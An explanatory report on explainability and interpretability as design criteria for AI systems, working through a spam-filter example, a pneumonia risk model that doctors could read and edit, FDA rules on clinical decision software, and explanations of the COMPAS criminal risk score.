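# Explainability and interpretability as design criteria for AI systems

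## What explainability and interpretability mean

Explainability and interpretability both concern how well people can understand an AI system. Explainability is a system's ability to give a particular person understandable and relevant information about how it produced its results, a definition close to that of the European Union's aviation safety agency. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow the workings of a model (the formula or program that turns inputs into outputs) without a separate explanation. Interest in the subject goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s. It revived once models that learn from data grew too complicated to read and began to influence decisions about medical treatment, bail and credit.

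### A filter people can read and a network they cannot

A hypothetical spam filter adds 2 points if a message contains "winner", adds 1.5 if it contains "free", and subtracts 3 if the recipient knows the sender. Any message that scores above 2 goes to the spam folder. "You are a winner, claim your free phone" scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 from a stranger and goes to spam, while the same message from a friend scores 0.5 and arrives. Anyone can check the sum and can also look for weak spots before the filter runs. For example, a stranger's message with "winner" but without "free" scores exactly 2, so it gets through.

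A neural network can do the same job. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, does arithmetic much like the filter's. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds the results and a constant. It then applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns any negative number into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer of neurons. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps until the network makes few mistakes on messages that people have already sorted.

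A small network for spam might take 5,000 words as inputs, feed them to 200 neurons and combine the 200 activations into one score. The network has just over a million weights, but its size is only part of the difficulty. Suppose one neuron adds 0.8 for "winner", 0.6 for "free" and 0.8 for "meeting", then subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. "Winner" alone gives −0.2, which becomes 0, so the word has no effect through this neuron. "Winner" and "free" together give 0.4, and so do "free" and "meeting", as in a colleague's note about a free hour for a meeting. "Winner" no longer adds a fixed number of points, and a reader cannot tell from an activation of 0.4 which kind of message produced it. To find out how the 0.4 affects the score, the reader has to follow it onward together with the other 199 activations.

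### Three questions about the same network

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that people can read how its inputs lead to its outputs. A spam filter that uses only twenty words is one example, and it might catch nearly as much spam as a neural network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes interpretable models as constrained in form. Her examples include a model that uses few variables and a model whose output can only rise as a certain variable rises. She places such models on a spectrum, because a light constraint like the second still leaves much of a model that people can't read.

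If the team keeps the network, it may want to know which words in the message about the free phone most affected the output. It can delete the words one at a time and see how the score changes. The result is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output produced afterward by a separate method or by the model itself. Such explanations take several forms. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, which people can read instead. A saliency map is a heat map marking the parts of an input that most affect the output according to some formula. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have led to a different output. For example, it might state that the message would have been delivered without the word "free".

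Deleting words does not show what the network computes between input and score. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the internal parts of a trained network and what they compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for it. The work must deal with a network's internals, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them, for example by switching a part off.

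Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how mechanistic interpretability differs from post-hoc explanation using an example from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heat map would have correctly shown that the answer came from the label, but not why the written word outweighed the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and to predict for other labels.

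Researchers disagree about how readable the parts of a network are. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and cases like it persuaded much of the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence and can now understand most neurons. Earlier work had mostly looked at what activates a neuron, but in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

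*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even with a clear label on every neuron, a reader of the largest model would still have a very long list to read. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but over the past year it has moved towards work that can help with safety within months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

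Some papers, including *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), classify mechanistic work as a kind of post-hoc explanation. This is reasonable because one common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of more recognisable features. It reproduces the original activations only approximately, so the researcher is studying a substitute for them. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, keep the three approaches separate but warn that they overlap and that one technique can serve several purposes. Separating them helps a design team because they answer different questions and require very different amounts of work.

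### When a model counts as transparent

"Readable" is still vague. The usual way to make it precise comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton found that papers claimed their models were interpretable without agreeing on what that meant, and distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent.

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The filter with three weights passes. A filter with 5,000 weights fails, though it does the same kind of sum.
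- *Decomposability*: each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp. "1.5 points for the word 'free'" has one. The neuron that adds up "winner", "free" and "meeting" has none that is obvious.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the filter does, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single best solution. For deep neural networks they have no such guarantee.

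So no family of models is inherently interpretable. Lipton points out that a very deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Weights that look meaningful can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, because the people most at risk are also likely to get vaccinated. Researchers still sort models by these senses. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can simulate them.

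### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A local explanation covers one output, and a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. In the filter the two are the same, because "winner" is worth 2 points in every message. In the network they differ, because deleting "winner" may change one message's score a great deal and leave the next message's score unchanged. A correct explanation of the first score is therefore little help in explaining the second. Lipton makes the same observation about saliency maps, which can look very different after a single pixel changes.

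An explanation can also be wrong about the output it covers. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed, while plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking maps and do better at their task, even though the maps would show nothing about the model's reasons. So neither better decisions by users nor a person's opinion that an explanation looks right is evidence of faithfulness.

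Erasure is a more direct test. If an explanation lists "winner" and "free" as the words that mattered, removing them should change the output, and removing the other words should not. Redundancy weakens this test, as Kadem and Zheng describe for the parts of a network. When two parts do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant unless they are removed together.

Rudin argues that every explanation of a black box (a model too complicated for anyone to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret) must be wrong somewhere, and that a user cannot tell where. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, but they want faithfulness graded by degree so that a team can say for which inputs an explanation is good enough to use. They apply the same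 standard to interpretable models. Many researchers had treated attention, the weight a language model gives each word of its input, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments produced very different attention patterns with the same predictions.

Language models can describe their own reasoning, which raises the problem in a new form. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. It is usually fluent and easy to follow, which makes it plausible, but it may leave out much of the computation. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

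### Two ways of using the words

Researchers do not agree on how to use the two terms. Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Rudin distinguishes interpretable models, which people can follow because of their form, from explainable machine learning, which adds a second model to account for a black box. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST (IR 8367), Broniatowski (2021) instead defines an explanation as a description of how an output came about, while an interpretation is what the output means for a person's decision. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

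The two usages conflict when applied to the spam filter. For Rudin, the sum 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 is visible because the model is interpretable. Broniatowski would call the same sum an explanation, and an interpretation would be closer to "this is probably a scam, so do not open the link". Four years later, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues still found that people often conflate the two properties, and set out to measure each with psychological tests in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025).

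The rest of this report uses the definitions given at the start. Interpretability is close to Rudin's sense because it refers to something a team can choose when it builds a model. Explainability is broader than Rudin's sense because the information may come from a post-hoc method or from the readable model itself. The words "relevant" and "particular person" reflect Broniatowski's concern, since a list of weights explains little to someone who cannot use it.

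### Understanding as a design criterion

A design criterion is a property that a team weighs against accuracy and cost before choosing a method. Once the team has built the spam network, it can still explain the network's outputs or study its internals, but it would have to start again to use the readable filter.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the weighing as a formula. Among the models on offer, the team looks for the one with the smallest value of

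average error + C × interpretability penalty

and may also rule out some models altogether. The constant C sets how much accuracy the team would give up for a more readable model. Let the penalty be the number of weights and the error the share of messages that end up in the wrong folder. With C at 0.001, a filter with 3 weights and 4 percent errors scores 0.04 + 0.003 = 0.043. It beats a filter with 40 weights and 2 percent errors, which scores 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. With C at 0.0001 the longer filter wins, by 0.024 to 0.0403. Counting weights is only one possible penalty, and Rudin and colleagues expect the right one to differ from field to field.

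Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a team must give up for transparency. Kadem and Zheng write that models that are transparent by design are usually, but not always, less capable. Rudin and colleagues say there is no evidence for a general trade-off. They report that most methods predict about equally well from tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of past strokes. They grant that neural networks do better on images, sound and text, and recommend networks built to be partly readable for those cases. Spam is text, so the hypothetical team should expect the simple filter to be somewhat less accurate, and should measure the difference before deciding. Some systems do not need this effort. Rudin and colleagues give the examples of advertising, where little is at stake, and tasks where a person can check or correct the output afterwards.

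*Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) treats explainability as a quality requirement, like security or usability, that can help or harm a system's other qualities. It defines a system as explainable only with respect to a particular aspect, addressee and context. An explainability requirement specifies who must be able to understand what about a system, when and in what form, and how someone will check this. The test for whether the system meets the requirement is called the acceptance criterion.

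An explanation may be meant for someone who builds the system, uses it, is affected by its outputs or inspects it. Builders look for faults, and Broniatowski expects detailed accounts of the mechanism to suit them best. A user who knows the field but not machine learning would probably find the same detail confusing. As an example of an affected person, Broniatowski describes a rejected applicant for a flat, who gains nothing from the coefficients of the landlord's model but can act on learning that a missing rental history counted against the application. In the spam case, the affected person might be a shopkeeper whose newsletters never arrive and who wants to know which words to change. An inspector who suspects that the filter blocks small shops more often than large ones needs a global account, because an explanation of one lost newsletter cannot show whether it does.

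## A hospital risk model that doctors could read

In the mid-1990s a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for people who do not need a hospital. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why and return to the problem with a model that doctors can read and correct.

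### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

A common measure of such models is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one pneumonia dataset, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. Logistic regression is a standard statistical model that adds up weighted inputs, much as the spam filter does, and converts the sum into a probability.

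Another method in the comparison produced if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read the rules, and one of them linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The records didn't show how they would have fared without that care. A hospital that relied on the rule to send asthmatics home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

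The researchers inferred that the neural networks had also learned the pattern, since they had trained on the same data, but nobody had found it inside one. They could have repaired this one fault, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or by training again without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that no rule had happened to reveal. Caruana and colleagues imagine that if pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, a network might rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression, which also gave asthma a negative weight, but one they could see and change.

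### A sum of curves

Logistic regression is easy to read partly because it is crude. Age gets a single weight, so ten more years add the same amount at 30 as at 80, unless someone first cuts age into ranges by hand. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve. The version that Caruana and colleagues used, called a GA2M, also has terms for some pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

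Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. Each x is an input such as age, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, each fᵢⱼ is a function of two inputs together, and β₀ is a baseline. The function g turns a probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The model adds its terms on this scale because any sum converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

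For one invented patient, only two terms matter, age and asthma. The baseline is −2.2, which on its own means a risk of about 10 percent. Age adds 0.8 and asthma subtracts 0.3, so the total is −1.7 and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.7), or about 15 percent. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the total becomes −1.4 and the risk about 20 percent. If the doctor sets it to 0.3 instead, the risk is about 25 percent.

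The training procedure learns the single-input curves first. It builds each one out of many small decision trees that use only that input. A tree might split patients at age 67 and add a little to the score of the older group, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by earlier ones. The sum of the trees is a curve that can follow the shape of the data. The procedure then looks for pairs of inputs that help explain the remaining errors, ranks them, and keeps adding the top pairs as long as they improve predictions on patients held back from training. The pneumonia data have 46 inputs and so 1,035 possible pairs. The model kept 10 pairs, which gave it 56 terms in all. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the spread of the results to compute error bars for the curves.

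Each single-input term becomes a line graph, with the input along the bottom and its contribution to the log-odds up the side. The age graph is flat at about −0.25 until 50 and climbs to about +0.35 at 85. Each term for a pair of inputs becomes a heat map, and the one for age and cancer shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest adults. The asthma graph has only two values, and in the 2015 model asthma again lowered the risk. A doctor can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Training shifts every graph to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change their average score.

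Once they could see all the model's terms, Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s researchers had not noticed. They suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no patients in that range. For 91 percent of patients, the records gave a heart rate of 0, which meant that it was normal or had not been measured.

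### What readability costs in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The pneumonia dataset has 14,199 patients, 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing, and 10.86 percent of them died. The second dataset comes from a large hospital and is used to predict which patients will return within 30 days of going home. It has 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing, with 3,956 inputs for each patient, and 8.91 percent of them returned.

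| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M scored highest on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees on readmission. The comparison leaves out the earlier neural networks, which had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset. That puts them at roughly 0.86, level with the GA2M. On this task, the hospital would have lost little or no accuracy by choosing the model its doctors could read.

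Two medical datasets are a narrow basis for a general claim. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test. It rates methods on 51 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053, using the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. The methods include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a current form of the GA2M. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ranking of 99 methods as of autumn 2026, and the table below shows six of them. The scores for the four lower entries come from combinations of several tuned versions of the same method.

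| Method | Type | Elo | Average error gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained table model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained table model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | additive model with pairs | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear | weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

LightGBM's lead of 156 Elo points means that it should beat the EBM on about seven datasets in ten. Elo measures how often a method wins but not by how much. The last column shows the size of the gap, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's, averaged over the datasets. By this measure, the EBM is only 3.5 percentage points behind LightGBM.

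Developers train pretrained table models on a very large number of tables, many of them synthetic. The model then takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. The EBM should beat Kumo-Tabular, one such model, on fewer than 2 datasets in 100, and the difference in error is large. Nobody can read a pretrained table model as a set of graphs. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most methods predict about equally well from tables, but they could not take these models into account. The theoretical argument that accurate simple models often exist does not show how often they reach this level of accuracy.

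Additive models did better in other comparisons. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better, though additive models were especially competitive on smaller datasets. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new GA2M on 300 datasets, and it ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. However, their model keeps every pair of inputs, which for the pneumonia data would mean 1,035 heat maps instead of 10.

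Even a few heat maps of pair terms may be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms of an EBM are often too jagged for a practitioner to check against what is known in the field. Koike restricts each pair term to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as ordinary GA2Ms.

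None of these accuracy figures would have revealed the asthma problem. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care. A model that rates asthmatics as low-risk therefore does better on the test, and a doctor who corrects the term will probably lower the AUC. Caruana (2017) made this point in a talk, using the example of an imagined model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95. He considered it unsafe to use until an expert had been able to understand and edit it.

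Erickson and colleagues restrict their benchmark to data where a random split into training and test rows is appropriate. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead tested a change between training and use by cutting a region out of each dataset, training on the rest and testing inside the gap. The GA2M lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets, although two datasets account for more than half of its average advantage. This is encouraging for patients unlike those in the records, but it does not apply to the asthma problem. The relation between inputs and outcome stayed the same inside the gap, while a hospital that changed who gets intensive care would change that relation.

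### Where reading and editing fall short

The graphs of a GA2M are faithful because they are the model, but they can still mislead a doctor about how an input affects patients. When two inputs rise and fall together, the training procedure can divide their joint effect in many ways. If two conditions always occur together, the predictions are the same whether the graphs add 0.3 for each, 0.6 for one and nothing for the other, or 1.0 for one and −0.4 for the other. In the last case, the second condition would appear to protect patients.

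Caruana and colleagues warn that such graphs, like the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu model, can change when someone adds or removes an input and retrains. This complicates the asthma repair because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 inputs. If the team dropped asthma and retrained, part of its effect could shift to the graphs for those two conditions. Editing the asthma graph after training avoids this shift, but doesn't remove any part of the effect already in the other graphs.

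Size is another limit. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, each with a meaning, so it is decomposable in Lipton's sense, but nobody could work through them all. Caruana and colleagues instead list the six terms that raise a given patient's risk the most. For one patient with a predicted 93 percent chance of returning, four of the six count earlier hospital stays, over the patient's whole history and over the last 12, 6 and 3 months. These four together add about 1.1 to the log-odds, which roughly triples the odds. The patient's doctor can get a good idea from the list of why the score is high, but the counts overlap, so the exact split between them means little.

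Such a list would be a poor way to find another error like the asthma one. The asthma term lowers the risk, so it would rank last, thousands of places below the terms shown. Someone has to inspect the whole model to catch it. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by their importance to the model, since a few usually matter far more than the rest. But a term that matters little on average can still matter a great deal for a small group of patients.

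The hardest limit is the data. Setting the asthma term to zero removes a wrong number but doesn't supply the right one, because the records contain little about asthmatics whom doctors treated at home. Randomly withholding care to find out would usually be unethical. The doctor's +0.3 in the invented example is a judgement. The other graphs come from the same kind of records and could have similar errors. If hospitals treated patients with very high fevers faster, the temperature graph would understate the danger of fever, but nobody would have a reason to question it because it would still slope upward, as doctors expect.

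Doctors may also correct something that is real. The age graph has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in insurance might explain the jump at 67. They suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but the jump at 86 could also be an accident of the data. A doctor who smooths out both jumps might remove a true effect. A study of apartment prices has tested how well people notice errors in a readable model.

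### The US rule on advice that clinicians can review

In the United States, whether clinicians can see the basis of a recommendation also affects how the law treats the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must use medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines, and support a health professional's decision without dictating it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, rather than rely primarily on the software.

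The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets these conditions in guidance that is not legally binding. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers identify the inputs and explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. They should describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether their patients resemble the ones in it. The software should also show the relevant facts about each patient and flag any that are missing. These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software" and even if the method is a trade secret.

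The FDA does not require an interpretable model, but a model's opacity can affect whether the agency treats software as a device. In one of its hypothetical examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and disclose its purpose and overall performance, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA would still treat the software as a device because clinicians cannot tell exactly which information it takes from the record, how the developers kept training and test data apart, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

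A GA2M supplies those variables directly, as a sorted list of terms for each patient. Developers of a neural network would need a post-hoc explanation to produce a similar list. The FDA notes that some developers may have to run usability tests, which can show whether clinicians understand such a list, but it does not require a test of whether the list is faithful to the model. Developers who want the exemption therefore have a reason to prefer a readable model, though those with a clear but unfaithful explanation might also qualify for it. Developers can also keep an opaque model and accept regulation as a device.

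Developers have struggled with the review condition. According to the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the disclosures that the 2022 guidance seemed to demand were virtually impossible to make, and it was unclear how to explain an output without revealing proprietary information. A GA2M sharpens this conflict in one respect, because publishing all of its graphs reveals the whole model.

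A readable model can still be regulated as a device because of what it predicts and how soon someone must act. An older FDA graphic listed risk scores among the outputs that make software a device. Under the more lenient 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a prediction of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same prediction for the next 24 hours remains regulated. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) attribute this to the review condition. The FDA reasons that people under time pressure rely too much on automated suggestions and have no chance to check them.

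The pneumonia model could probably meet the exemption's condition on inputs if a radiologist rather than the software read the chest X-rays. But the FDA would probably still regulate the model, however readable its 56 graphs were, because an emergency doctor who has to decide within minutes whether to send a patient home has little time to study them.

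## Criminal risk scores: explaining a secret score or replacing it

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again. Defendants in US courts have not been able to inspect it the way doctors could inspect and edit every graph in the pneumonia model. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. By 2018 officials had used it on more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

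COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it from surveys and theories of crime, and Rudin thinks it would count as an interpretable model if the company published it. The company's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent crime in outline:

−w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × vocation and education + w × history of noncompliance

Each w is a weight, which may differ from term to term. The guide doesn't give the values. The last three inputs are subscales, which together summarise up to 26 answers from a questionnaire. The software converts the total into a grade from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that the risk score has only six inputs, and that most of the 137 inputs critics often attribute to COMPAS serve to assess a person's needs.

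### What outsiders could infer

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to public records of later arrests. Officials there used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a medium or high score as a prediction that the person will be arrested again within two years. By that standard, COMPAS was correct for 65 percent of 7,214 defendants. Its mistakes differed by race. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45 percent of black people and 23 percent of white people had a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, 28 percent of black people and 48 percent of white people had a low score.

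To find out what drove the scores, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether COMPAS will give someone a medium or high score. Its inputs were race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person was later arrested again. The regression predicts an 18 percent chance of a medium or high score for a white man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and is not arrested again, and a 26 percent chance for a black man with the same details. ProPublica's finding that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score comes from the ratio of these two figures.

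This regression is a surrogate model for COMPAS. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that it misstates what the score depends on because of how it handles age. ProPublica used three age groups, so its regression treats a 25-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. Black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants, with median ages of 27 and 33. If COMPAS gives younger people higher scores within each age group, the regression may attribute part of the effect of age to race.

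To isolate the effect of age, Rudin, Wang and Coker looked for people with no criminal history whose current arrest was their first, since the other terms in their scores should be as low as possible. These people form the lower edge of a plot of score against age. The formula in the guide implies that this edge is a straight line, but it bends at ages of about 33 and 50. On the fitted curve, a 25-year-old scores about 0.8 higher than a 44-year-old before the conversion to grades.

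They then subtracted the age curve from each person's score and trained four kinds of model to predict the rest. In the paper's 2018 preprint, adding race to the inputs lowered the best model's typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history.

Rudin, Wang and Coker's reconstruction also rests on assumptions they could not check. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which may well be related to race, and adding race helped all four models slightly. The company responded that the formula in the guide was "clearly informal", a reply they quote in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) and take as a sign that the company does transform age, as they had guessed. ProPublica's error rates are unaffected, because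 counting mistakes requires no assumption about the formula.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

Outsiders had only recorded scores to work with, but someone who can run a model on any input can do more. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a small surrogate model around a single output. Suppose a secret formula gives a score of 7 to people who are under 25 and have prior arrests, and 3 to everyone else. LIME would explain one young defendant's 7 in four steps.

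1. *Vary the input.* LIME switches facts about the defendant off at random. With two facts there are four versions: young with priors, young without priors, older with priors, and older without priors.
2. *Query the model.* The secret formula scores the four versions 7, 3, 3 and 3.
3. *Weight nearby cases.* Versions more like the real defendant count for more. Let the weights be 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1.
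4. *Fit a simple model.* The weighted sum that fits best is 0.33, plus 3.2 for being young, plus 3.2 for having priors.

In general, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to be explained, z runs over the varied inputs, π(z) is the weight of each, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice, the penalty limits how many input variables the explanation may list.

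The fitted sum gives the real defendant 6.7, close to the true 7, and it correctly implies that either change would lower the score a lot. But it fails for defendants who differ more from the real one. It predicts that a young person without priors scores 3.2 points higher than an older person without priors, while the secret formula gives both of them 3. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that the explanation holds near the case being explained, and they suggest measuring how well it fits there and telling the user.

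Such explanations can expose faults that accuracy figures don't reflect. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that one prediction relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". The explanations also have errors. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the sampling and fitting introduce uncertainty that users should not overlook.

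Rudin objects that a surrogate that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent. In a county with 7,214 defendants, about 721 people would receive an explanation for a score they did not get. One of them might have a high score, while the surrogate predicts a low one and cites a clean record as the reason. The average also doesn't show who these people are. A surrogate that fails mostly on women over 45 could be wrong about nearly all of them and still reach 90 percent.

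Even in the 90 percent of cases where a surrogate agrees with the original model, it may do so for different reasons. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, a surrogate could predict many scores correctly with the rule "high risk because the person is black", even if the original never uses race. Rudin would call such results summaries of predictions rather than explanations. Explanations can also be designed to hide a model's bias.

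### A rule list in place of the score

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues asked whether a model that anyone could read would predict as well as COMPAS. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for short lists of if-then rules. From ProPublica's data it produced this one, printed in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017):

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
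- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has 2 or 3 prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule that fits determines the prediction. A 30-year-old with five prior offences doesn't meet the first two conditions but meets the third, so the list predicts arrest.

Angelino and colleagues call such a list provably optimal. This means that no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower value of

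share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

This weighs error against readability as in the spam example, with λ in place of C. At λ = 0.005, which they used in their main comparison, an extra rule has to remove at least half a percentage point of error. With 122 candidate conditions there are about 1.8 million possible lists of three rules, and far more of four. CORELS avoids checking most of them by calculating the lowest value that any continuation of an unfinished list could have. Suppose the best complete list so far has a value of 0.35. If the first three rules of another list already misclassify 34 percent of everyone, any list that begins with them has a value of at least 0.34 + 0.015 = 0.355, because later rules cannot undo those mistakes. CORELS can therefore discard all of these lists. Once it has examined or discarded every possible list, the best one it has found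 is the optimum.

The proof applies only to the training data and this one family of models. It doesn't show that the list will be the best for new defendants, that no other kind of model could do better, or that the rules are fair.

Angelino and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the data into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this for each part. The lists varied slightly from round to round. On average they were right for 66.5 percent of people and COMPAS for 66.0 percent, but the results varied by nearly 2 points between rounds, so the difference means little. Random forests and the other standard methods they tried did no better. All these comparisons depend on ProPublica's files, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a problem with the two-year data.

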